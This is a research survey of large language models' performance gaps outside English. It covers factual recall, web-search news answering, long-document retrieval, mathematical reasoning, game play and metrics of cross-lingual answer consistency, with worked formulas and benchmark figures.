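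The newest proprietary model in *MuBench* was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Its average score across languages was 6.9 points below its English score on factual recall and 2.3 points below on MMLU. These scores are not directly comparable with the base models' scores, because Han and colleagues graded GPT-4o's written answers, but for most tests of the base models they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it had translated itself.

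Many African languages are missing from these tests. AfroBench covers 64 African languages with 22 datasets, for tasks that include translation, reasoning and question answering. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) summarizes the results on the blog of Lelapa AI, which helped develop the benchmark. Models did far better in English, and their performance in a language correlated strongly with the amount of digital text in it. Smaller models trained for one task sometimes did better than large general ones, but Lelapa AI has a commercial interest in this result because it develops small models for African languages. The first two results agree with the other evidence here, but they show only the direction of the gap, not its size for current models.

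Newer models seem to be narrowing the gap in translation. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models and found that low-resource languages still had a steep disadvantage, but that it shrank with successive releases. This is useful support for the trend in Anthropic's figures because the test was private and covered many developers. However, it measured how well models preserve meaning in translation, not whether they know facts.

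The same models were much worse at judging grammar. Professional linguists wrote correct and incorrect sentences in each language, and Burkert and colleagues measured how well the models told them apart on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached only 0.36, and most were near chance. The linguists had selected sentences that current models found difficult, so ordinary text would give better results. Still, the models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a text in the user's language is correct.

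### Chatbots that search the web for news

A model's parametric knowledge ends with its training data. To answer questions about more recent events, a chatbot has to search the web, find a suitable page and take the answer from it, so its accuracy in a language also depends on what the search finds.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026. They collected each day's articles from six regional services of BBC News: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service, each with five possible answers, about details such as the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in the Indian city of Kanpur. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on.

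| Chatbot | Accuracy across all six languages (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 |

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that chatbots' average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five languages, but only 79.3% in Hindi. Hindi was the weakest language for every chatbot. Even excluding GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest, the chatbots gave wrong answers to about 16% of the Hindi questions, compared with 5–8% of the questions in the other languages.

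Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worst in Hindi on the news questions, but a weak command of Hindi is not a likely cause. In Anthropic's June table, the model kept 96.7% of its English accuracy in Hindi on translated exams, slightly less than in Arabic (97.2%). A model that scores nearly as well on an exam in another language as in English may therefore still answer poorly in that language when it has to search.

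The local BBC teams write their own articles, so the questions differed between languages. BBC Hindi had more stories about local events, transport and education, which were harder for the chatbots in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the Hindi gap shrank but did not disappear. They think the choice of topics contributed to the gap, but that problems with search and indexing mattered more.

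One question, based on a BBC Hindi article, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after correctly reading an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues classify such errors as "source divergence", which accounted for 32.7% of the 1,497 wrong answers across all six languages. In another 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant or sufficient material.

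Citations provide more direct evidence that the chatbots had trouble finding Hindi articles. Grok 4 cited BBC News between 7.9 and 9.2 times a day in each of the other five languages but only 2.1 times in Hindi. For Hindi questions, the chatbots together cited the English Wikipedia (3.1% of citations) more often than any Hindi news site, including the leading Hindi-language outlet, Aaj Tak (2.2%).

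It is less certain that English sources cause the Hindi gap. The 3.1% share is small, and the English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, where accuracy was about ten points higher. Source divergence accounted for similar shares of the errors in Hindi (38.5%) and French (39.5%), although the chatbots had no comparable problem in French. English sources plausibly led to some of the wrong Hindi answers, but the search systems may also have had fewer usable Hindi pages to choose from.

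The breakdown of errors has its own weaknesses. The three language models that classified the wrong answers all agreed in only 54.5% of cases. With an accuracy of 69.0%, GPT-4o mini also gave about 650 of the 1,497 wrong answers, so the breakdown largely describes an old model. A stronger reason to blame search is that the chatbots seldom misread a correct source once they had found it, a mistake that accounted for 3.3% of errors.

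These accuracy figures are all probably higher than users would experience. With search off, models still chose the right answer to 51–61% of the questions, compared with 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the options and the models' background knowledge helped considerably. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options and had the chatbots write their own answers in a one-day test in April 2026, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

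BBC News is easy to find on the web, so less prominent sources might give worse results. It also restricts automated access by AI companies, which puts chatbots that comply with these restrictions at a disadvantage. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made the searches favour English pages, so a user in India might get better results in Hindi.

### When English is not the best language

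Models do not always do best in English. ONERULER, a test by researchers at the University of Maryland, Microsoft and UMass Amherst, measures how well models find information in long documents in 26 languages. In its main tasks, the researchers hide a sentence such as "The special magic number for 'book' is: 12345" in the text of a book and ask the model for the number. The documents are 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long.

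United Nations University's *How Far Can AI Read?* reports that models were most accurate in Polish, at 88%, in the two longest versions of the test. English came sixth at 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom at 62.1%. The models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking may be different for current models.

Polish may not have a real advantage over English. The test used a different book in each language, which could account for the four-point difference. The Chinese result is too low for the choice of book to explain, and it is surprising given how much Chinese text is on the web. Part of the cause was an instruction to answer "none" if the text did not contain the requested number. In Chinese, the models often answered "none" when the number was there. The instruction also lowered accuracy in English, by 32%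 on the simplest task with the longest documents.

Low-resource languages still did badly, and Hindi, Swahili, Tamil and Sesotho (spoken in southern Africa) were all among the bottom six. The average gap between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. A model that handles a short Swahili text well may therefore fail on a long one. Long documents also use up a model's capacity faster in some languages. One Tamil document was 42,124 tokens in Google's system and 103,990 in Qwen's.

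The language of the instructions affected accuracy too. For English documents of 64,000 tokens, the models' average accuracy fell from 91% to 71% when the instructions were in Korean instead of English. For Korean documents of 128,000 tokens, it rose from 61% to 77% when the instructions were in English instead of Korean.

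## Does reasoning get worse outside English?

When a model answers a factual question wrongly in Bengali, it may never have learned the fact or may be unable to retrieve it in that language. A mathematics problem avoids this ambiguity because it supplies the facts the model needs. If a model solves the problem in English but not in Bengali, it must have misunderstood the question, reasoned incorrectly or failed to state the answer properly.

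Most models solve fewer problems outside English, and small models can lose more than half their accuracy. Much of that loss seems to come from misreading the question.

### Three points of failure

Suppose someone asks a model this problem in Swahili: "Asha buys 3 bags of 8 oranges. One orange is bad. How many good oranges does she have?" The answer is 3 × 8 − 1 = 23.

The model may fail to understand the sentence about the bad orange and calculate 3 × 8 = 24, which is correct arithmetic but leaves that orange out of account. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show a real case in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* The small model Qwen3-4B had trouble understanding the Swahili wording of an orange problem, ignored the one bad orange and gave the wrong answer.

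A model that understands the problem can still reason badly, for example by adding 3 and 8 instead of multiplying them and getting 10. It can also reason correctly to 23 but then write a different number in its reply, run out of tokens before it finishes, or ignore the format that the grading program requires. Most tests grade only the final answer, so misunderstanding the problem, reasoning badly and failing to state the answer all look the same in the score.

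### Harder exam questions in 29 languages

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for the models of early 2025. It has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. The questions come from a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options and more multi-step problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them, other models checked the translations, and professional translators rated samples in 15 languages. Some questions, such as those on law, still require knowledge, so a lower score does not always mean worse reasoning.

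The table shows accuracy in six languages for some of the strongest of the 36 models. DeepSeek-R1 and the second version of Qwen3-235B write a long chain of thought.

| Language | GPT-4.1 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) | Qwen3-235B, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 80.7 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 67.6 | 78.7 |
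| Swahili | 71.9 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 70.8 |
| Zulu | 65.0 | 53.7 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 36.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 was only two points less accurate in Hindi than in English, but more than 20 points less accurate in Yoruba and Wolof, a language of Senegal. It scored no higher than DeepSeek-V3 in English but 9 to 14 points higher in the four African languages, so longer reasoning narrowed the gap between those languages and English. Reasoning did not always help, however. It raised Qwen3-235B's score by 14.5 points in Swahili but hardly at all in Zulu, and it lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's score in Yoruba from 25.7% to 18.8%.

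Some low scores reflect failures to state an answer. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 40.8% in English, 0.6% in Yoruba and 0.0% in Czech. Guessing at random among ten options would score about 10%, so the model must often have given no answer that the grading program could read.

Average scores have since risen. AnotherWrapper's *Mmlu Prox* (2026), a leaderboard of published results, listed Qwen3.7 Max first with 87% on 20 August 2026, while DeepSeek-R1 led the 2025 comparison with about 75%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 82.2%, while the slightly larger Qwen3-32B averaged 66.3% in its reasoning mode in 2025. But the newer scores may come from different test settings, and the leaderboard does not break them down by language.

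A model can average 87% and do much worse in a few languages. If the average covers all 29 languages and the model scores 90% in 25 of them, it averages about 68% in the other four.

### Mathematics in 18 underrepresented languages

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing mathematics test, PolyMath, to 18 more languages. These range from Hindi and Polish to Lower Sorbian, spoken by about 7,000 people in eastern Germany. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked every machine translation. They corrected all 500 problems in Uzbek and Kazakh but fewer than ten in Hindi.

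The test has 125 problems at each of four levels, from school exercises to olympiad problems. Each level counts twice as much as the one below it:

score = (*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + 8*a*₄) / 15

Here *a*₁ is the accuracy on the easiest problems and *a*₄ the accuracy on the hardest. A model that solves all the easiest problems and no others scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

The 27 reasoning models tested scored an average of 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in four high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Most scores were low, so these gaps are larger in relative terms. Languages with more text and labelled data generally ranked higher (a rank correlation of 0.65).

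Small models were often unstable across the two groups of languages, while larger and newer ones, especially GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were much steadier. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had almost no gap (6.3 and 6.1), but it answered only about a quarter of the problems in the required format. Its scores are close to what a model would get by answering only the easiest level. Many of its outputs were probably cut off, because they were about ten times as long as GPT-5.4's and Hämmerl and colleagues had set a limit of 2,000 tokens.

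Models that scored well also tended to follow instructions well, while scores correlated only moderately with translation ability (0.45). Part of the link with following instructions comes from the grading program, which counted a correct answer as wrong if it was outside a marked box. Larger models also did consistently better, so the finding does not show that following instructions matters more than size.

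To understand the scores in *PluraMath*, annotators read selected models' reasoning on 12 problems per level. In the underrepresented languages, the reasoning was less coherent and switched more often from the user's language, usually to English. In every language group, models frequently failed to finish within the limit. Low scores therefore reflect all three failures, and the gap between language groups might change if the limit were higher.

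### Separating misunderstanding from bad reasoning

To distinguish the failures, Kang and colleagues gave models problems from PolyMath in ten languages and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The models usually reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question.

To remove failures to understand the question, they inserted its correct English version at the start of the model's reasoning. To remove failures in stating the answer, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest problems.

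| Language | No help (%) | Answer taken from the reasoning (%) | English version inserted (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 82.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 70.9 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 90.1 |

The model solved three times as many problems in Swahili with the English version. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response made little difference, so the model rarely found the right answer and then failed to report it.

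The two kinds of help can overlap, so Kang and colleagues measure each one's effect twice, with and without the other, and take the average. For Swahili, the effect of understanding is:

½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points

By the same calculation, stating the answer accounts for about 2.3 points of the 67.2-point gap with English. The 6.4 points that neither kind of help recovered count as failures of reasoning, although some may have other causes. Misunderstanding thus accounts for about 87% of the Swahili gap. In German it accounts for only about 2 of 8.5 points, but with 125 problems per level, small gaps are hard to divide reliably.

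Hämmerl's team found translation errors in PolyMath's non-English questions, so the correct English version may help partly by fixing errors in the Swahili. But the model still reached 85.3% when given GPT-4.1's English translations of the Swahili questions, so most of those questions must have been clear enough for a stronger model to understand. In Telugu, GPT-4.1's translations raised accuracy only to 80.5%, compared with 87.7% for the correct English version, so errors in the questions may matter more there.

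The pattern was the same on harder problems. On competition-level problems, Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% in English and 28.8% in Swahili, and inserting the English version of the questions raised the Swahili score to 50.4%. The larger gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, started with smaller gaps between languages. On the easiest problems, it kept an average of 91% of its best score across the languages, compared with 82% for Qwen3-4B. Inserting the English version raised these averages to 94% for gpt-oss-20b and 95% for Qwen3-4B.

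*PluraMath* seems to contradict this, since translating problems back into a high-resource language rarely improved scores there. But the two experiments differ. The translations in *PluraMath* came from NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and may have lost details that a correct reference version keeps. The tight token limit also cut off many answers, which a better translation would not prevent.

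The same differences may explain the much stronger link with translation ability in the earlier experiment. There, the quality of a model's translations into English had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of its best score it kept in a language. The evidence that misunderstanding is the main problem is strong for Swahili in two fairly small models given enough tokens. It is weaker for languages such as Chuvash, which only *PluraMath* covers.

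### The language of the chain of thought

Models may learn during training to restate a Swahili question in English and then reason in English. Kang and colleagues cite research in which rewarding a model only for correct answers pushed its reasoning towards English. Developers can counter this by starting the chain of thought with a phrase in the user's language or by rewarding the model for reasoning in that language. According to earlier studies that Kang and colleagues cite, both methods often lower accuracy or require expensive training examples.

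The benefit of reasoning in English depends on how well the model translates the question. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) compares how Qwen2.5 models from 2024 did on school-level word problems when they reasoned in the language of the question and when they first translated it into English themselves. Translation raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on model size. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose in French (from 48.8% to 57.3%) but fell in Spanish (from 75.2% to 70.4%) and Bengali (from 37.6% to 33.4%).

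Extra training in long English reasoning had a much larger effect, raising this model's average from 55.2% to 75.6%. Elhady and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model quoting parts of the question and then thinking about them in English. But the same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's Swahili score from 19.8% to 8.8%. Models trained this way also used about three times as many tokens per answer as models trained to agree across languages, which did slightly better on average (76.9% for the larger version). Training for agreement aims to improve reasoning in the question's own language, so English reasoning is not the only way to reach high accuracy.

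Reasoning in the user's language can take more tokens than reasoning in English. With Qwen3's tokenizer, the *PluraMath* problems were notably longer in Hindi, Odia and Amharic than in English. A chain of thought in these languages is likely to be longer too, so it costs more and reaches a fixed token limit sooner.

English reasoning is also harder to check for a user who doesn't read English. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that expressed doubt in its chain of thought about the Swahili wording, considered other readings and then answered wrongly. Users typically see only the final answer, so they would not learn of the doubt.

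Even access to a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it understood the question. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge this from the chains of thought of two other models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misunderstandings it caught and the share of understood questions it correctly passed, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7% for Qwen3-4B and only 51.9% for gpt-oss-20b. A small detector trained for this task scored 85.5% and 75.4%, respectively.

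Forcing the model to reason in Swahili would let a Swahili reader check the reasoning, but that reasoning may be a poor guide to the answer. *PluraMath*'s annotators found the reasoning less coherent in underrepresented languages. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a study of 65,000 chains of thought in which the reasoning failed to support the model's answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. Some of the unsupported answers in low-resource languages were still correct.

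### The same model playing against itself

Many uses of a model require a series of decisions, rather than the single answer that an exam question tests. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language affects these decisions by having two copies of the same model play each other in text-based games. One copy received the rules and game state in one language, and the other received them in a second language. Because both copies had the same trained weights, neither should win more often over many games if the model's skill did not depend on language.

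The study used three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B. The models played six games in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese, using translations checked by native speakers. For each pair of languages, they played 400 games with each side going first, for a total of 518,400 games.

The margin is wins minus losses, divided by total games. If the English copy wins 60 games out of 100 and loses 40, its margin is 0.2. On average, English was the strongest language for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest.

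The gap between the best and worst languages varied widely by game. Averaged across the models, it was 1.07 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, and 0.13 in Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker. Some losses reflect trouble stating a move rather than choosing one, because a model that failed to correct an illegal move lost the game immediately.

The game Nim shows the skill itself more clearly. Players take objects from piles, and a known calculation gives the best move. Qwen and Ministral mentioned this strategy and played the best first move much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the mentions in those two languages came from the few games in which the model switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The models had therefore learned the strategy but could not reliably use it in every language.

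Cheng and colleagues also changed the language of the reasoning but not the language of the game. In tic-tac-toe, Gemma did worst in German, with a margin of −0.22. When it reasoned in English about the German game, its margin rose to 0.20, close to the 0.25 it achieved when everything was in English. In SimpleTak, a game about connecting two sides of a board, the same change recovered about 60% of the difference. Since the game text stayed in German, much of the weakness in these games must have come from reasoning in German rather than reading it.

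This complicates the result from the mathematics problems, where misunderstanding caused most of the loss. Those models reasoned in English, so the experiment could not show how well they would have reasoned in Swahili. Together, the two studies suggest that a model may have a skill it can use in English but not fully in the user's language, even when that language has as much text as German.

It remains unclear whether skills carry over between languages better than facts do. Once Qwen3-4B had the question in English, its accuracy on the Swahili problems came within about seven points of its English score, so most of its mathematical skill carried over. But *Skill Issue* does not directly compare skills with facts, and the Nim strategy is partly knowledge rather than skill.

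The *MuBench* results for Qwen3-14B are also inconclusive. The model's gap between English and other languages was smaller on common-sense sentences than on factual recall, but after a correction for guessing, its common-sense score outside English was only about a third of its English score. *Skill Issue* tested only small models, so its results may not hold for larger ones.

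## How often does the same question get different answers in different languages?

A model may answer the same question differently in Bulgarian and Korean even if its scores in the two languages are similar. How often this happens depends on the model, the questions and how differences are counted. In the Swiss voting test, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly consistent across languages. On factual questions in twelve languages, two small models from 2024 gave the same answer in all twelve for fewer than one fact in ten.

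### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is plain agreement:

agreement = questions with the same answer in both languages / all questions

In the earlier example of a Latvian speaker's own test, the model answered 136 of 200 questions correctly in both languages, 24 only in English, 8 only in Latvian and 32 in neither. If it gave the same wrong answer in both languages to 12 of those 32, its agreement would be (136 + 12) / 200, or 74%.

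The measure in *Fair Fact-Checking*, called directional consistency, leaves out the shared mistakes:

directional consistency = right in both / right in English

In the example, this is 136 / 160, or 85%. The result depends on the starting language. Of the 144 questions the model got right in Latvian, it also got 136 (94%) right in English.

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) describes an older measure that treats both languages alike. It divides the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one, which gives 136 / 168, or 81%, in the example. Researchers applied it in 2020 to mBERT, an early multilingual model, and the highest score they found was 34%, between English and Dutch.

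### Why agreement needs accuracy beside it

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in each of two languages. If it makes its mistakes on the same questions, both answers are right 80% of the time. If it never fails on the same question twice, 20% of the questions go wrong in one language and another 20% in the other, so both answers are right only 60% of the time. For accuracies *a* and *b*, the general limits are:

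max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share right in both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one language does not change the chance of a mistake in the other, the share is *a* × *b*, or 64% in this case. Two models with identical accuracy can therefore differ by up to 20 points in how often both users get a right answer. Agreement cannot replace accuracy either, because matching wrong answers also count as agreement.

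Models are usually more consistent across languages than they would be if their errors were independent, because a hard question tends to be hard in every language. With independent errors, directional consistency would equal the model's accuracy in the other language. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, the eight models averaged 72.7% accuracy outside English but 84.3% directional consistency.

| Model | Accuracy outside English (%) | Directional consistency (%) |
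|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3B | 67.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama-70B | 75.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 77.0 | 90.3 |

When Mistral-7B judged a claim correctly in English, it misjudged the same claim in the other languages 28.5% of the time. That is a poor result for a true-or-false task, where guessing would get half wrong. Results in individual languages can also be much worse than the average. Llama-3B did little better than guessing on Arabic claims, and the much larger DeepSeek-67B was far weaker in Arabic than in any of the other six languages.

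Full agreement becomes much rarer as languages are added. If a model were 80% accurate in each of twelve languages and its errors were independent, it would answer only about 7% of questions correctly in all twelve (0.8¹²). von Rad and colleagues counted how often each of two models gave the same answer in all twelve test languages, using factual questions with four options.

| Model | Right in all 12 languages (%) | Same wrong answer in all 12 (%) | At least one language differs (%) |
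|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.3 | 1.7 | 93.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 96.8 |

Low accuracy explains much of the disagreement in these figures. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 54% accuracy in the nine higher-resource languages and 42% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. If its errors were independent across languages, it would answer about 0.03% of facts correctly in all twelve. The actual share was 5.3%, so the facts it gets right in different languages overlap considerably. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the count treats a fact as a failure if the answer deviates in even one language.

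### Does consistency rise by more than accuracy explains?

Because a more accurate model also agrees with itself more often, a rise in agreement may be only a by-product of better accuracy. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, devised a test for this. They sort each pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right or both wrong. They then take the agreement rate that the old method had within each group and apply it to the new method's mix of groups:

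expected agreement = Σ P_old(agree | group) × P_new(group)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two languages. Under the old method, both answers are right for 50 questions, one is right for 20, and both are wrong for 30. The answers agree for all of the first 50, none of the 20, and 6 of the 30, so agreement is 56%. A new method changes the groups to 65, 15 and 20. If the answers in each group agreed at the same rate as before, 65 + 0 + 4 = 69 pairs would agree. If 73 agree, higher accuracy does not explain four points of the 17-point improvement.

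Diskind and colleagues applied the test to general facts in 13 languages. When they asked each question directly in its own language, the answers in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time. Having the model work through each question in all 13 languages and taking a vote raised agreement to 74.1%. The agreement expected from accuracy alone was 68.1%, so accuracy accounts for about 18 of the 24 points gained and leaves 6 unexplained. Having the model reason only in the question's own language raised agreement to 58.5%, compared with an expected 56.8%.

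To check whether such differences were due to chance, Diskind and colleagues used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the two methods within each group and combines the results. They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the method's effect while holding the group constant. At the same level of correctness, the odds of agreement were about 2.4 times as high with the vote as with the other method (e^0.89, where 0.89 is the regression coefficient). Both analyses gave p-values below 0.001.

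The unexplained six-point gain is less desirable than it sounds, because most of it must come from questions that the model got wrong in both languages, where it now gave the same wrong answer more often. When a question has one right answer, two right answers nearly always agree, and a right and a wrong answer nearly always disagree. Directional consistency would not count matching wrong answers.

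### Comparing whole rankings

A model may rank the answer "Dutch" just above "Portuguese" when asked in English and just below it when asked in Swahili. Plain agreement, which compares only the top answers, counts this as a complete mismatch, although the model's knowledge is almost the same in both languages. Qi and colleagues proposed RankC (ranking-based consistency) to measure how similar the full rankings of answers are, whether or not the top answer is right. Much later work on consistency builds on RankC, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains the same calculation step by step.

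For each question, both languages have the same list of *M* candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability. P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC is a weighted average of these shares, with most weight on the top of the list:

RankC = *w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*_M × P@*M*

*w*ⱼ = e^(*M* − *j*) / (e^(*M* − 1) + e^(*M* − 2) + … + e^0)

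With three candidates, the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the English ranking for the official language of Suriname is Dutch, Portuguese, English, and the Swahili ranking is Portuguese, Dutch, English. The top answers differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two contain the same candidates, so P@2 is 1, and P@3 is always 1. RankC is 0.245 + 0.090, or about 0.335. If only the second and third candidates had changed places, RankC would be 0.665 + 0.245 × ½ + 0.090, or about 0.88. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all questions.

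Even random rankings get a RankC above zero, averaging about 16% with ten candidates and about 38% with four. This makes scores hard to compare between tests with different numbers of candidates. For Qwen-2.5-7B, von Rad and colleagues report a RankC of 62.4% on their own four-option questions and 43.6% on the benchmark of Qi and colleagues, which has nearly ten candidates per question. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100 gives about 40 and 33, which removes most of the difference.

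The original results were very weak by the same standard. Qi and colleagues tested models from before 2023 on about 6,800 questions in 17 languages, and BLOOM-3b, a model with three billion parameters, had an average RankC of only 25%. Its answers were most consistent between closely related languages with the same script, and Russian and Ukrainian were the most consistent pair. Yet the model chose London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian when asked where David Cameron worked. English had a RankC of 52% with Spanish and 49% with Vietnamese, but only 26% with Hungarian and 24% with Greek.

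An experiment with false facts suggests that these scores reflect shared knowledge. Qi and colleagues altered BLOOM-3b's weights so that its English output named Microsoft instead of Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. With the two companies' scores scaled to add up to 1, Apple's fell from 0.93 to 0.12 in Spanish but only from 0.99 to 0.91 in Greek. They made six such changes, and each spread to Spanish and Vietnamese much more than to Hungarian and Greek.

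Larger versions of BLOOM were more accurate but barely more consistent. A fivefold increase in size raised the average RankC by two points. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, by contrast, directional consistency was much higher for Llama-70B than for Llama-3B. This contrast is partly because directional consistency rises with accuracy in the other language. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

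### Comparing repeated answers

RankC requires the probability of every candidate, which many commercial models do not reveal. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times in each language and compare how often each answer comes up. One way to compare the two distributions, *P* and *Q*, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It first takes their average, *A* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2, and then measures how far each is from it, summing over all answers:

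distance = √( ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *A*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *A*) )

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose a model is asked for the chess player Boris Spassky's citizenship ten times in English and ten times in Spanish. In English it answers Russia eight times and France twice, and in Spanish it gives each answer five times. The distance is about 0.27.

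*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* used this measure in July 2026 as a baseline before trying to reduce the differences. It covered Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Bulgarian and Korean agreed least, with a mean distance of 0.28, and Spanish and Swedish agreed most, with 0.13.

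The subject of the question mattered more than the pair of languages. The mean distance was 0.41 for people's occupations, 0.40 for their cities of origin and 0.36 for their religions, but only 0.13 for capital cities. A question about a capital usually has one correct answer, while a person may have several occupations. The dataset also deliberately includes questions with several valid answers or a disputed one, so a large distance does not mean that either answer is wrong.

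A mean distance of 0.28 could mean that the model shifts its preferences slightly on most questions, as in the Spassky example, or that it gives entirely different answers to 28% of them and identical answers to the rest. Some of the distance may come from how the answers were processed. GPT-5.1 translated them into standard English terms, and if it used a broad term for one answer and a narrow term for an equivalent one, the two would look like a disagreement. In a preliminary check, gpt-oss-20b was very weak in languages other than English, and this weakness may have raised the averages.

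### Separating language from chance

Ten answers are a small sample, so two batches of ten can differ even if the language stays the same. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering Russia and a 20% chance of answering France in both languages. Two batches of ten would then have an average distance of about 0.16, which is more than the 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish. If the model always gives the same answer, sampling adds no noise. The noise in a real test therefore depends on how consistently the model answers each question.

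The control is again to repeat the test in the same language. With two batches of answers in Korean and two in Bulgarian, researchers can measure how much more the answers differ between the languages than within each one. Only that excess is evidence that language matters. The batches should also include different wordings, because a model may react to a phrase rather than to the language. Qi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fierro and Søgaard, who reworded questions within single languages and found that multilingual models often changed their answers in every language tested.

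The July baseline drew each wording at random from five versions, so its distances include this effect. *Inference-Time Steering* argues that the differences were not sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both randomness settings. This repeated pattern makes a real difference plausible for Bulgarian and Korean, whose distance was more than twice that of Spanish and Swedish. But it does not show how much of the 0.28 is noise, and the noise could be larger in those two languages if the models were less confident in their answers there.

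Another control is to collect more answers. Random differences roughly halve each time the sample quadruples, while a lasting difference between languages remains. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this method to ask whether models favor different answers in different languages or are only less certain in some of them.

Suppose a model has ten possible answers to a question, and the right one has a 60% chance in Hindi, with the rest spread evenly over the others. If its preferences in Hebrew have the same order but are half as strong, the right answer's chance falls to about 29%. A single Hebrew answer is then usually wrong, but the right answer is still the most likely one, so picking the most common of many answers will tend to find it. If the model instead prefers a wrong answer in Hebrew, sampling more answers makes that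 wrong answer more likely to win the vote. When the right answer has a 99% chance in Hindi, halving the strength of the model's preferences still leaves it at about 77%, so disagreements between languages should be concentrated among facts the model is only moderately sure of.

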